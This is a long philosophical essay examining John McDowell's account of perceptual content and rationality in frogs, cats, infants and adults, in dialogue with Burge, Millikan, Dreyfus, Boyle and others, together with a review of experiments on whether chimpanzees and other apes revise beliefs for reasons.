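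Burge's own account is closer to McDowell's than their exchange suggests. In *Perception* (Burge 2022), he treats perception as the most primitive kind of representational mind and holds that what a creature's perceptual states represent depends on its surroundings and its species' history. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez 2014), he discusses how psychologists find out what an animal perceives. He expects the answer to involve the kinds of thing that matter when such animals eat, mate and find their way around, and adds that the animal must be able to discriminate whatever its states represent. These conditions resemble McDowell's two controls on what a frog learns, namely what it needs to be informed of and what its equipment allows.

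Unlike McDowell, Burge has a definite test for perception. In *Review of Tyler Burge*, which covers Burge's 2010 book *Origins of Objectivity*, Schwarz explains that Burge distinguishes representing something from merely carrying information about it. Schwarz quotes Burge's definition of perception as "a sensory capacity for objectified representation". Burge thinks a creature has this capacity if it has perceptual constancies, because these allow it to respond to things themselves and not just to the stimulation they cause.

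Burge's test could distinguish frogs from the bacteria that steer by the earth's magnetic field, which McDowell's idea of competence gave no clear reason to treat differently. The bacteria react to the pull of the field on the magnets inside them, and if they have no constancies, Burge can say that they sense the field but perceive nothing. But his test may be too broad. Many cameras adjust to the colour of the lighting, so that a white shirt comes out white indoors and outdoors. If reacting to light is not representation, it is unclear why correcting for the lighting should be. Burge could reply that a camera is not an individual with needs, but then he would be relying on the life of the whole animal, as McDowell does.

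Burge has a better argument for treating content as real, which is that psychologists use it in their explanations. They explain how people see accurately and when people fall into illusions, and they could not do this without distinguishing accurate states from inaccurate ones. Burge says in the interview that this usefulness in science justifies the notion of representational content, and that it needs no further justification from philosophers or biologists.

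### Content from biological function

Defenders of teleological theories of content, or teleosemantics, think biologists can go further and say that states inside an animal really are about something. Millikan explains what a state is about by how its use helped the animal's ancestors, whereas Neander, in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), explains it by what the state has the function of responding to. On Neander's view, a cell in a toad's brain that evolved to respond to things with a certain shape and motion represents things of that kind, and may misrepresent if something else sets it off.

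Burge objects that biological functions cannot explain accuracy, because the task of a perceptual state is "to get something right, not to get something done". A rodent that takes every rustle for a predator may live longer than one that is usually right. Millikan can reply that the nervous rodent's alarms are false even though they are useful, because its ancestors benefited from such alarms only when there was a predator. So the example shows that usefulness and accuracy are different, but not that evolution is irrelevant to what the alarms mean.

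McDowell discusses Millikan in "Naturalism in the Philosophy of Mind" (1999), which appeared in Portuguese as *Naturalismo na filosofia da mente* (McDowell 2013). The paper concerns her criticism of Gottlob Frege, the German logician. Frege held that if a rational person can believe that Cicero was bald and at the same time deny that Tully was, she has two different thoughts, although Cicero and Tully were the same man. Her thoughts differ in what Frege called their sense. Millikan argues as follows:

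1. Someone whose mind is intact would have to be able to grasp senses, and so have particular things in mind.
2. A mind is intact if the machinery in the head is working properly.
3. But healthy machinery in the head cannot guarantee that a person has a particular thing in mind, since this depends partly on her surroundings.
4. So Frege's account of sense is wrong, and rationality belongs to a system that includes both the head and the world.

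McDowell accepts the reasoning but rejects the second step. He holds that having an intact mind just is being able to think rationally about things. He asks what does the thinking on Millikan's account. She agrees that the machinery in the head has only "mechanical rationality". McDowell thinks it would be absurd to say that a person's surroundings help to do her thinking. He grants that we would have nothing to think about without an environment, but he holds that the thinker is the person, who also sleeps and walks. In the original English, which the course handout *Naturalism* quotes, he complains that "the rational animal finds no place in the picture".

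McDowell uses the paper to recommend what he calls liberal naturalism. On this view, thinking is natural because it is part of how human beings live, even though we understand it by asking what justifies what rather than by finding laws of nature. He rejects "restrictive" naturalism, which counts as natural only what fits into a system of natural laws. He counts Millikan's biology as restrictive because a well-functioning brain, like a healthy kidney, has no reasons for what it does.

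This may be a good reply on behalf of human thinkers, but frogs do not justify anything, so McDowell's reason for denying that laws and functions can explain thought does not apply to them. He calls it irrelevant that evolution produced our ability to think about things, presumably because this would only explain how we came to have that ability. But Millikan and Neander claim that evolution also determines what a frog's states are about, and McDowell offers no separate argument against this.

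Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), gives a related account of content inside the nervous system. He begins with things an organism reliably achieves in varied circumstances because evolution, learning or its own survival has favoured them. On his account, an inner state has content if the organism achieves these results by exploiting a relation between that state and the world. Place cells in a rat's brain, for example, are each active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to activate one another. If the rat's brain uses these connections to plan routes, then for Shea they represent how the places are arranged. The rat gets to its food because they represent this correctly, and would go the wrong way if they did not.

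Shea does not claim to explain conscious experience or a person's beliefs. Someone could therefore accept his account of the rat's brain and agree with McDowell about what it is for a woman to see a cat. Shea and McDowell disagree about whether the content of place cells is merely as-if. Shea thinks it is real because it explains why the rat succeeds or fails, and because the cells and their connections exist. McDowell thought in 1994 that a description could be indispensable to science and still be only as-if. He supported this by pointing out that the cells understand nothing, but Shea does not claim that they do.

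### Minds without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin reject both accounts. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) and *Evolving Enactivism* (2017), they argue that basic minds have no content. When scientists say that nerve cells carry information, they usually mean that the cells' activity varies regularly with something else, as the number of rings in a tree varies with its age. Hutto and Myin think that only something that can be true or false has content, and a connection of this kind is neither. They also doubt that biological functions can supply content. On their view, evolution can explain why a frog's responses are directed at certain things, but nothing represents the world as being a certain way until there are social practices in which people correct one another.

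They therefore agree with McDowell that brain states have no content of their own, but they would also deny that a frog is informed *that* something is moving in front of it. If an experimenter stimulates the frog's optic nerve and the frog snaps at nothing, they can say that its response missed its target without supposing that it seemed to the frog that something was there. McDowell remarks that such denials look like a prejudice, but this does not answer them, since they have an argument for their denial and agree that the frog is in touch with its environment.

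McDowell could find a better answer in Burge's work. An animal may respond to the actual size of its prey at different distances, even though the image on its retina changes. Psychologists can then ask whether it judges the size correctly and try to predict when it will make mistakes. This is evidence that the animal gets things right and wrong, rather than only responding to them. Hutto and Myin could redescribe the results as successful and unsuccessful responses, but they would have to show that this explains the errors equally well. McDowell could use the evidence without giving up his view of the visual system, because for him perceptual constancies like this one explain what an animal's equipment enables it to perceive.

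### How neuroscientists use the word "representation"

Neuroscientists constantly say that brain activity represents things, but it is unclear what they mean, so their findings may not settle whether representation begins inside the nervous system. In *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* (Middlebrooks 2025), the philosophers Luis Favela and Edouard Machery discuss their survey of about 800 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers. Participants read descriptions of typical experiments, such as one in which part of a person's brain becomes active when she looks at pictures of faces. They then rated from 1 to 7 whether this activity was about the faces, carried information about them or represented them.

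Many participants chose ratings near the middle. They also seemed to have no firm view about whether a representation should be in a single cell or a large network, or about how reliably the stimulus must cause it. Neuroscientists were very reluctant to say that the brain *mis*represents anything. If the activity typical of faces occurs when someone is looking at a house, they do not say that the brain misrepresents the house as a face. Machery compares their use of "representation" to the way smoke is a sign of fire, because smoke cannot misrepresent a fire in the way a map can misrepresent a city.

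The survey gives McDowell some support, because it suggests that when neuroscientists speak of representations, they often don't mean states with content that could be false. It does not show that there are no such states, and the middling ratings may reflect the wording of the questions. Rosa Cao, a philosopher at Stanford, thinks researchers may use the word "representation" confidently in ways the survey did not test. The results do not undermine Burge, whose argument depends on how psychologists explain accurate perception and illusion, not on what they call a representation.

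Favela would like neuroscientists to stop using the word "representation", but Machery suspects its vagueness helps people in different fields talk to each other, as the vagueness of "gene" may do in biology. Frances Egan, a philosopher at Rutgers, defends using the word as a kind of gloss on what scientists find in the brain, which is close to McDowell's idea of as-if content. John Krakauer, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins, says nobody who spent a week on a neurology ward could doubt that people have mental representations, since disease can take them away. But he thinks the activity neuroscientists have called "representation" since the early studies of the visual cortex is something quite different. Cao is happy for neuroscientists to keep using the word, so long as they don't pretend that this activity already explains how people think about things.

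## Whether animals without reason perceive and act as we do

McDowell published two accounts of perception in 1994 that are hard to combine. In *The Content of Perceptual Experience*, a frog is literally informed that something is moving in front of it. In *Mind and World*, human experience owes its content to conceptual capacities, which other animals lack. Together the two works seem to commit him to three claims that cannot all be true:

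1. A frog's perception has content, since it informs the frog of something.
2. Perception has content only if conceptual capacities are at work in it.
3. Frogs have no conceptual capacities.

McDowell can avoid this problem by restricting the second claim to people. His argument in *Mind and World* is about experiences that give someone a reason to believe something, and we don't expect frogs to justify beliefs. But the content of a frog's perception belongs to the whole animal, so he can't treat it as merely "as-if" content, like the content of its visual system. He has to accept that some creatures perceive things without concepts, but he denies that people also have perceptions of this kind and then apply concepts to them. So he needs to explain how a frog and a woman can both perceive that something is moving, although no part of her seeing is just like the frog's.

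### Environment and world

*Mind and World* borrows a distinction from the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer between living in an environment, as mere animals (those without reason) do, and living in a world, as human beings do. A mere animal's needs shape its life from moment to moment, and the things around it matter as problems or opportunities, such as something to eat or to run from. Human beings have needs too, but a woman who sees a cat on a chair can wonder how old it is even though nothing she needs depends on the answer. Gadamer called this a "free and distanced orientation", a phrase Sachs (2011) discusses in *The Shape of a Good Question* when explaining McDowell's view of animals.

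McDowell thinks that animals are sensitive to features of their environment and feel pain and fear, so he isn't reviving Descartes's view that they are machines. 鄭 (2008), in *World and Subject*, points out that Gadamer's contrast also helps McDowell avoid Descartes's view that human beings are immaterial souls. For McDowell, reason is part of how one kind of animal lives. Marino (2015), in *Aesthetics, Metaphysics, Language*, connects this point with McDowell's idea of second nature.

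The contrast makes animal life sound more driven by need than it is. Kittens play, and a well-fed dog will explore a new house. The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre complained in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) that philosophers who draw a single line between humans and other animals group very different animals together, although a dolphin's life has little in common with a crab's. McDowell could answer that a curious dog still can't ask whether the house really is as it seems. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the contrast depend less on needs than on the ability to think about reasons.

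### Responding to reasons as such

McDowell (2018), in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, explains this ability by comparing it with an animal's flight from danger. An antelope that sees a lion has a reason to run, and it runs because of what it sees. McDowell says such an animal is doing what it makes sense for it to do. In a way it is even justified in taking itself to be in danger, as a woman is when she sees a car coming at her.

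But McDowell thinks the antelope does not respond to the danger *as* a reason. To do that, it would have to step back from its inclination to run, ask whether it should run, and conclude that it should. A creature that can do this has a kind of freedom, because it can decide whether to act on the inclination. McDowell holds that only language makes this possible. Someone who can say how things are can step back from a fact and consider what it is a reason for.

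McDowell thinks that a woman who jumps out of the way of a car is able to think about danger as a reason, even if she has no time to do so before she jumps. It is hard to say how this ability shows in behaviour. She might run towards the car because there is a child in the road, but an antelope may also turn on a predator to protect her calf. In the antelope, a stronger inclination may have overcome a weaker one, whereas the woman can think that the child's danger is the better reason. An observer might see no difference, and psychologists have designed experiments with apes to look for one.

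McDowell says little to show that *only* language could provide this ability. An animal might check its inclinations in other ways, for instance by stopping to look again before it runs. He would presumably say that the animal is finding out more about the danger, not considering whether danger is a reason to run. That seems right, but it shows only that looking again is not enough for this ability.

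The 2018 paper also corrects *Mind and World*. The book contrasted showing that something is reasonable with showing that it follows from a law of nature, as in mechanics. Neither fits the antelope, which has not assessed any reasons but does not run in the way that a stone falls. McDowell now says that there are other ways of making sense of things. We can explain what animals do by their purposes and their awareness of their surroundings, and mean this literally. He is even willing to call their awareness knowledge. He adds that denying concepts to animals is a choice of terminology, so he has no factual disagreement with someone who prefers to say that an antelope's intelligent flight shows that it has the concept of danger.

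This greatly reduces the difficulty about the two works of 1994. The frog is informed of something, and McDowell declines to call its perception conceptual because he reserves that word for creatures that can respond to reasons as such. He does not think the difference between these creatures and others is a matter of terminology. He also claims that reasons for belief, unlike the simplest reasons for action, have no counterpart in the lives of other animals. This is hard to reconcile with his remark that an animal can be justified in taking itself to be in danger, which looks like such a counterpart.

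### Animals' own reasons

Susan Hurley, an American philosopher who wrote on animal minds, thought that animals could act for reasons without having concepts. In her view, conceptual abilities are general, so someone who can reason about danger here can also reason about danger in places unrelated to their own needs. An animal's reasons may be tied to one kind of situation. For example, it might be good at working out who outranks whom in its group but unable to reason in the same way about food. But Hurley insists in *Making Sense of Animals* that these can still be the animal's own reasons, at the level of the whole animal.

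MacIntyre argued for a similar conclusion from the way dolphins hunt together, each adjusting what it does to a goal they share. He also argued from human development that a child who begins to ask whether her reasons are good ones must already have reasons. If nothing counted as a reason until someone reflected on it, she would have no reasons to reflect on.

McDowell can accept most of this. He finds precursors of reasons in the goals and awareness of other animals, so he does not think that reasons first appear when people acquire language. He agrees with Hurley that the antelope's reason is its own in the sense that what it saw and wanted explains why it ran. Hurley does not claim that the antelope has considered the reason and accepted it. They still disagree about how much changes when a creature becomes able to reflect.

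Richard Rorty, the American pragmatist, thought that nothing of philosophical importance changes between animals without reason and us. Sachs quotes his description of an unbroken series that begins with amoebae adjusting to the temperature of the water and ends with people starting revolutions. Rorty did not deny that explaining behaviour by reasons differs from explaining it by physics, but he doubted that the gap between rationality and elementary particles was any bigger than the gap between those particles and the monogamy of birds.

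Sachs defends McDowell by arguing that scientists can describe the continuity between people and other animals, while philosophers describe what it is to experience a world, which brings out the discontinuity. This defence does not fit what McDowell wrote later. In 2018 he finds both the continuity and the discontinuity in how we make sense of an animal's behaviour by what it wants and perceives, so the continuity he describes is not a result of evolutionary biology.

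### A cat stalking a bird

McDowell recognises a kind of action between movement at will and the deeds of a person who can give reasons. His example comes from Anscombe. A cat creeps along with its belly to the ground and its whiskers twitching. If someone asks why, "It's stalking a bird" is a good answer, and that answer refers to a future in which the cat has caught the bird. Anscombe used the question "Why?" to pick out intentional action, so she was willing to say that the cat intends something, even though it can't answer the question itself.

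O'Shaughnessy thought that animals in general can move at will, but that only those whose behaviour is directed at the future have intentions. McDowell describes these animals as at least "proto-rational" and treats their intentions, like ours, as a form of willing.

McDowell leaves the term undefined, but his lecture suggests three grades of action. Some animals only move at will. A frog snapping at a speck may be an example, though McDowell does not classify frogs. A cat also has an intention in action. Only rational animals form intentions purely for the future, so a cat can be stalking a bird but can't plan to stalk one tomorrow. An animal that stores food for a need it does not yet have would be a difficult case. McDowell could say it has an intention in storing the food but not a further intention to eat it in the winter.

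The cat is also a problem for McDowell's general account of intention, on which an intentional action is the exercise of a practical conceptual capacity and the agent can state what she intends. A cat has no such capacity, in McDowell's sense, and can't state anything. He must mean that this account applies only to people, so he still needs to explain what the cat's intention is about. We could look for an explanation by adapting his two questions about the frog, asking what a cat would have to aim at to live as cats do and what its equipment enables it to aim at.

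### Dreyfus and the frisbee

Hubert Dreyfus thought McDowell overstated the role of reason in adult human life. He compared knowledge to a building. He said philosophers study the upper floors, where people make judgements, and ignore the ground floor, where people cope skilfully with their surroundings without concepts, as animals and infants do. There, he thought, people respond directly to affordances, Gibson's word for what surroundings offer an animal, such as a ledge to sit on or a gap to go through.

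One of Dreyfus's examples was Chuck Knoblauch, a second baseman for the New York Yankees. Knoblauch began to think about his throws to first base and could no longer make them reliably, although he still threw well when he had no time to think. Dreyfus took this to show that thought disrupts skill, and that no thinking subject directs what a player does while he is fully absorbed.

McDowell replied that Dreyfus assumed that reason always involves stepping back from a situation and applying general rules to it. Knoblauch's trouble shows that monitoring one's arm while throwing is a bad idea, but not that concepts have no part in an ordinary throw. 鄭 makes a similar point, that arguing from this example confuses having conceptual capacities at work with paying attention to what one is doing.

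In another reply to Dreyfus, McDowell compared a dog that catches a frisbee with a person who catches one on impulse while crossing a park. Nagase (2026), in *The Intimate Harmony Between the Intellect and Sensibility*, quotes his explanation of the difference. The person is "realizing a concept", meaning that her action falls within the scope of her practical reason. If someone asks why she caught the frisbee, she can answer, even if she only says that she felt like it.

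Dreyfus could say that the question changes her state. She can describe the catch after someone interrupts her, but it does not follow that the catch itself involved concepts. Bergamin (2016) defends a view of this kind, on which practical experience must be translated before it becomes the content of conceptual capacities. He thinks people share this kind of untranslated experience with other animals, though he criticises Dreyfus for underrating how much the conceptual and the non-conceptual depend on each other in people.

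McDowell has a good answer where the description is simple. The woman can say "I'm catching a frisbee" without observing herself or working it out, which suggests that she already knew what she was doing. This is much less plausible for the angle of her wrist, which she probably can't describe. But McDowell doesn't need to claim that she knows it, since he denies that people intend their movements in such detail. So Dreyfus may be right about how she moves her hand while McDowell is right about what she is doing with it.

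McDowell agrees that people respond to affordances as animals do, but thinks that for a person they are also "data for her rationality". A dog sees a gap in a hedge and runs through it. A farmer may do the same, but she may also conclude from the gap that her sheep have got out.

### Whether reason is an addition

The gap in the hedge may still look the same to the dog and the farmer. Christopher Peacocke, a British philosopher, used this kind of thought against McDowell. His argument runs roughly as follows:

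1. A cat and a woman can both see a wall as being a certain distance away.
2. The cat has no concepts.
3. So a creature can see a wall in this way without using concepts.
4. So the woman's experience of the wall has non-conceptual content too.

McDowell can accept the first three steps and reject the last. In *Mind and World* he says that people, like other animals, have perceptual sensitivity to their surroundings, but have it in a special form. Two things can have something in common without sharing an ingredient. A red door and a blue door are both coloured, but the red is not made up of a neutral colour that both doors have and some extra redness.

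This blocks the argument but does not show that its conclusion is false. Peacocke could point out that the cat and the woman may judge the distance by similar mechanisms and jump equally well. The simplest explanation might be that they are in the same kind of perceptual state. McDowell would say that the mechanisms only enable them to see, which is also his answer to Burge.

Michael Ayers, an Oxford philosopher, objected that McDowell made experience "quasi-linguistic", although seeing a wall is nothing like reading a sentence about one. 鄭 answers that Ayers assumes a division between the senses and the intellect that McDowell rejects. The objection has also lost some force since 2008, when McDowell stopped saying that experience has the form of a complete claim.

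Matthew Boyle, a philosopher in McDowell's tradition, defends him in *Additive Theories of Rationality* (2016). On an additive theory, people perceive and desire much as other animals do, but have a separate capacity to examine their perceptions and desires and to control what they do about them. Boyle prefers a transformative view, on which reason changes what perceiving and desiring are. Similarly, animals take in nourishment as plants do, but they do so by looking for food and wanting it, which makes feeding a different activity in an animal than in a plant.

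Boyle argues that additive theories have two problems like those of Descartes, who had to explain how a soul and a body could affect each other and how they could make up one person. If perception in itself has nothing to do with reasons, it is unclear how it can give us grounds for a belief rather than merely cause one. And if reason only supervises an animal that does the perceiving, the thinker and the perceiver are separate, like a rider and a horse, when in fact the woman who thinks about the wall is the one who sees it.

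The comparison with a rider is not decisive, since people often acquire new abilities, such as reading music, without becoming two subjects. The problem about how perception gives us reasons is more serious, but McDowell's own view of frogs weakens it. If a frog can be informed that something is moving without having any concepts, its perception already presents it with a fact. A creature that could be informed in the same way and also had concepts could presumably use that fact as a reason. As Byrne said of the woman who judges that a tile is square, it would need concepts to make the judgement but not to see what it judges. The more literally McDowell means that frogs take in facts, the less he needs a transformation to explain how perception supports our beliefs.

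### Radiologists and bees

A defender of the transformative view should also be able to say what difference reason makes to seeing itself, apart from what people do with what they see. Nagase gives the example of an expert radiologist, who can detect a lesion in an X-ray in less than a fifth of a second, too short a time for a voluntary eye movement. A layperson may see only the vague shape of a rib cage in the same image. The radiologist has learned that fluid in the lungs blocks X-rays and leaves white traces, and she has used this knowledge to train herself to notice them. Practice with X-rays is not enough, since the technicians who take them do not become as good at this.

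Nagase bases a definition on such cases. A capacity is conceptual, or "systematically rational", if its owner can improve it by actively exploiting connections between features of the situations in which she uses it. A chess player improves in this way when she learns how the position of a queen affects the value of moving a knight. This definition gives McDowell a further reply to Dreyfus, because it concerns how someone acquires and maintains a capacity and does not require her to reflect while using it.

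Nagase accepts that capacities can be conceptual to different degrees, and that some animals have them. Bees find their way outside the hive by the sun and gravity, and inside it by smell. Following the philosopher Peter Carruthers, Nagase credits them with something like a concept of each kind of space. But bees can't combine the two, for instance to plan a better route through the hive to a point outside. Hurley used the phrase "islands of rationality" for flexibility limited to particular contexts. Nagase places people further along the same scale, largely because language lets them apply what they have learned in one context to any other.

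The bees do not clearly meet Nagase's own condition. They exploit connections between cues to get home, but the definition requires them to *improve* their ability by exploiting such connections. The radiologist does this deliberately, by thinking about how X-rays work, and nothing in the example suggests that a bee does anything similar. The radiologist's case also doesn't show that reason transforms all human seeing, since people can see that a wall is close without learning anatomy.

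McDowell would not object to the word "concept" for bees, but he would object to treating the difference between rational and other animals as a matter of degree. Nagase argues for a sharper difference elsewhere. Because people can talk, they can hold one another responsible and have a say in what matters in the life they share. This may well be the most important difference between people and bees, but it is an ethical difference, and it leaves the difference in perception a matter of degree.

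### Infants and people with diminished reason

A scale has an obvious advantage in describing human infants. In *Mind and World*, McDowell says that infants are mere animals who differ from other animals only in their potential. Bakhurst (2015), in *Training, Transformation and Education*, describes the usual picture of how this potential develops, in which a child first learns to conform to correct practice without understanding the reasons for it, then gradually understands more, and finally masters the practice rationally.

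It is hard to say when on this path a child acquires her first concept. McDowell follows Sellars in holding that a person has colour concepts only if she knows which conditions are good for telling colours by looking. A two-year-old who calls a ball red knows very little about lighting. McDowell can say that she does not yet have the concept, or that she has it in part. The second answer would bring him closer to Nagase. Sachs reports that Jennifer Welchman, a philosopher influenced by John Dewey, proposed a "piecemeal approach" of this kind, on which a creature can enter a narrower space of reasons before it has full command of a language.

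*Mind and World* and the later lecture also have different implications for infants. According to *Mind and World*, children become intentional agents mainly by learning a language. By the lecture's standard, a baby who crawls across a room to get a ball seems to have an intention in action, just as a cat does. The lecture gives the better description, since it would be odd if a cat could intend things that a ten-month-old baby could not.

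Tumulty considers what McDowell's view implies for people with impaired rationality. In the Münster lecture that Willaschek published, McDowell says that making judgements is the paradigm of using conceptual capacities. A man with severe dementia may no longer make reasonable judgements. If he has lost his conceptual capacities, McDowell seems to imply that he now sees his daughter much as a cat would, and few people who care for such a patient would accept that.

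Boyle's work suggests the reply that "rational animal" describes the human species. Human beings are rational even though illness or injury deprives some people of their reason, just as cats have four legs even though some cats have lost one. This explains why we think of the man's condition as a loss, but not a cat's lack of reason. But we cannot infer from a truth about the species what this man takes in when he sees his daughter. It may be more accurate to say that he has kept some conceptual capacities and lost others, since he may recognise her face after he has forgotten her name.

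McDowell discusses frogs, cats, infants and adults in different works and never compares all four, so the following table is partly a reconstruction.

| | What McDowell grants | What he does not grant |
|---|---|---|
| Frog | It is literally informed that something is moving in front of it. | Conceptual capacities. He does not say whether it has intentions. |
| Cat | It is aware of its surroundings, may know things about them, and has intentions in action. | Intentions purely for the future, and the ability to respond to reasons as such. |
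| Infant | It perceives as other animals do and has the potential to acquire reason. | Conceptual capacities, until it begins to learn a language. In *Mind and World*, also intentional agency. |
| Adult human | She can see facts in a form that she can put into words, make plans, and consider whether her reasons are good ones. | A layer of merely animal perception beneath her conceptual experience. |

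## Experiments on whether apes respond to reasons

McDowell thinks an antelope that runs from a lion has a reason to run but can't ask whether it is a good one. A similar question would arise for a chimpanzee that heard what sounded like food rattling in a box and then learned that a stone had made the noise. Hanna Schleihauf, a psychologist at Utrecht University, and her colleagues gave chimpanzees this problem and several simpler ones in a study published in *Science* in October 2025.

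### Stronger and weaker clues

The chimpanzees live in a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. According to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*, between 15 and 23 of them took part in each of the five experiments. In the first two experiments, one of two boxes contained food. The chimpanzee got a clue favouring one box and chose one, then got a clue favouring the other and could choose again. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Chimpanzees Weigh Evidence to Make a Smart Choice*, seeing the food was the strongest clue, followed by hearing it rattle and then seeing traces of it.

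*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, reports two experiments with 15 chimpanzees. In both, the chimpanzees changed boxes more often when the weaker of two clues came first. Each time, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. If the chimpanzees had always followed the latest clue, they would have changed boxes equally often whichever clue came first.

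The chimpanzees need not have thought about evidence to do this. Perhaps the sight of food attracts them more than a rattle does, and they go to whichever box attracts them most. Popular Science's *Chimpanzees shock biologists with rational thinking* reports that Schleihauf and colleagues also found that the choices matched computer models of rational belief revision. But simple attraction predicts much the same choices.

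Two further experiments test this explanation a little more strictly. ScienceAlert describes one that added a third box, for which the chimpanzees had no clue. When the experimenters took away the box with the strong clue, the chimpanzees mostly chose the one with the weak clue. They had evidently not forgotten the weak clue, though a weak attraction to that box would also explain their choice.

In the other experiment, the chimpanzees heard either the same piece of food rattle again or a second piece drop into the box. They were more likely to change their minds after hearing the second piece, which was a new clue. If each sound simply added to the box's attraction, the repeated rattle should have had an effect too. But many animals respond less to something repeated, as toads do to a familiar worm-like pattern, and a box with two pieces of food may be more attractive than a box with one.

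A defender of McDowell can accept all these results. Like the antelope, a chimpanzee that follows the better clue is doing what it makes sense for it to do.

### The stone in the box

The fifth experiment comes closer to McDowell's dividing line. Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, explain why by distinguishing two ways new evidence can count against a belief. Suppose someone believes her phone is on the dining table. If she looks and sees no phone there, she has overriding evidence, which supports the opposite belief. If she learns instead that the person who told her it was there is unreliable, she has undermining evidence, which removes her reason for the belief but doesn't show that the belief is false.

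Melis and Monsó think an animal can respond to overriding evidence without reflection. For example, a gazelle that hears a rustle just stops believing that the waterhole is safe. But they argue that responding to undermining evidence requires a thought about evidence, such as the thought that a certain source is unreliable. An animal that could do this would therefore meet even the strictest standard set by philosophers who regard rationality as uniquely human, and they count McDowell among these philosophers.

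*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* reports such a test with 22 chimpanzees. In one version, a chimpanzee chose a box after seeing what looked like food through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it. In the control condition, the screen was transparent, so the original clue was still good. In the other version, the chimpanzee chose a box after hearing a rattle. The experimenter then revealed either a stone, which could have made the noise, or, as the control, a leaf, which could not. The chimpanzees changed boxes more often after the picture or the stone than after the transparent screen or the leaf. A difference this large would again arise by chance less than once in a thousand times, and there was no sign that it depended on whether the clue was seen or heard.

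The result with the leaf rules out the simplest explanation, that chimpanzees abandon a box when something inedible comes out of it. Chimpanzees eat leaves and so might find them less off-putting than stones, but that would not explain the result with the picture.

Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, are sympathetic to Melis and Monsó's conclusion but find the evidence for it unconvincing. They argue that the new evidence made the earlier clue irrelevant rather than just casting doubt on it. This is debatable for the stone, since a box can contain both a stone and a piece of apple. But if the chimpanzees assumed that each box held one hard object, finding a stone would tell them that the box held no apple. After seeing a leaf, they would stay with the box because something else in it must have rattled. On this explanation, the chimpanzees reasoned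 quite well about what was in the boxes and what had made the noise, but they did not reason about evidence.

McDowell's defender can adopt this explanation. A chimpanzee could act on the thought "A stone made that noise", which is about the box, without having the thought "So the noise was no reason to expect food", which is about a reason. But people usually do the same. A woman who sees the stone just stops expecting an apple. Like the woman who jumps out of the way of a car, she may be able to think about her reason, but her behaviour does not show that she can.

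### Learning that a source is unreliable

Niederl and Virányi raise a more general objection, which they call the Acquisition Problem. Animals in these studies usually learn that a source is misleading by being misled repeatedly, so they may just form a bad association with it. In one study they discuss, a person first pointed reliably to the container with food, then sometimes pointed to the empty one, and finally pointed reliably again. By the final stage, dogs tended to ignore this person, though they would follow someone new. They may have thought the first person was unreliable, or they may have stopped associating that person's pointing with food.

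A better test would change the situation after the animal has learned about the source. Blakey and colleagues tried this with two-year-old children, dogs and pigs in *Nonverbal Rationality?*. According to *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*, one person reliably indicated which of two screens hid a reward, while another was right only half the time. Both people then began indicating a screen with a new action. Neither the children nor the animals were less willing to follow the unreliable person.

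This result doesn't show that dogs and pigs can't recognise unreliability, since they may have found the task confusing. Success would also have been hard to interpret, because an animal could form a bad association with a person and not just with a gesture. Niederl and Virányi suggest letting animals learn from others that a source is misleading, so that the source never disappoints them directly.

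### The silent cup

The explanation in terms of stones and noises depends on apes understanding what makes a box rattle. Josep Call, who later took part in the *Science* study, had tested this two decades earlier. In *Inferences About the Location of Food in the Great Apes* (Call 2004), he gave 12 chimpanzees, 8 gorillas, 6 orangutans and 4 bonobos a choice between two cups, only one of which contained food. The apes could look into the cups or listen while the experimenter shook them.

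In the most interesting trials, the experimenter shook only the empty cup. It made no sound, and as a group the apes chose the other cup, although they had neither seen nor heard any food. Stimulus enhancement, a preference for whatever an experimenter has handled, can't explain their success, because it would have led them to the empty cup. *Comparative cognition in three understudied ungulate species* discusses this possible explanation in a similar test with bison, buffalos and giraffes.

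Call ran control tests to check whether the apes simply liked noisy cups or disliked silent ones that someone shook, and found neither preference. He also found no sign that the apes had learned to use the sounds during the study. He concluded that they understood that food causes the noise, and had not merely associated the two.

Results differ for other species. *What happened?* reports that capuchin monkeys can find food by its rattle but fail when the experimenter shakes the empty cup. *Grey parrots use inferential reasoning based on acoustic cues alone* (Schloegl, Schmidt and colleagues, 2012) reports that grey parrots, which are only distantly related to us, do use inference in this kind of task.

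It is less clear what kind of inference this is. An ape might reason that the food is in one of two cups, that it isn't in this one, and so it must be in the other. Or it might just avoid a cup it takes to be empty, which leads to the same choice when there are only two. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, report that when apes search several tubes and find all but one empty, they rarely choose the last without looking inside. *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring* still calls it debatable how far animals can infer events they do not observe.

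McDowell could accept even the most generous reading of Call's results, on which the apes work out where the food is. An ape could infer from one cup's silence that the food is in the other, without asking whether the silence is a good reason to choose the other cup. But the results do count against the view that animals without language react only to what they can see or hear at the moment.

### Checking again

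Apes also look for more evidence when their evidence conflicts. In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues (2022) showed 18 apes two boxes with windows in their sides. Each box contained a reward, and one reward looked bigger. After the ape chose, the experimenter turned the boxes to show a second view. In some trials, magnifying and minimising lenses made the other reward look bigger. The ape could then choose again straight away or first peek into the boxes from above. Before the test, every ape had shown that it knew it could peek.

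The apes peeked more when the two views conflicted, as did a group of 66 five-year-old children, but a group of 64 three-year-olds did not. O'Madagain and colleagues conclude that apes keep track of the reasons for their decisions. The evidence for apes in particular is weaker than this suggests, because the main test found a significant effect for apes and children together and no significant difference between the groups. But a later analysis found that conflict made more difference to the apes in this study than in a second one, in which the conflict was with another ape's choice.

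Conflict might make an ape hesitate, and the ape might have learned to look around whenever it hesitates. O'Madagain and colleagues reply that participants looked in the boxes, where the answer was, rather than at random. When the views conflicted, participants were also more likely to look first into the box that the new view did *not* favour, which suggests that the earlier view still mattered to them. But they had originally chosen that box, so they may just have gone back to it first. That wouldn't explain why they peeked more often when the views conflicted.

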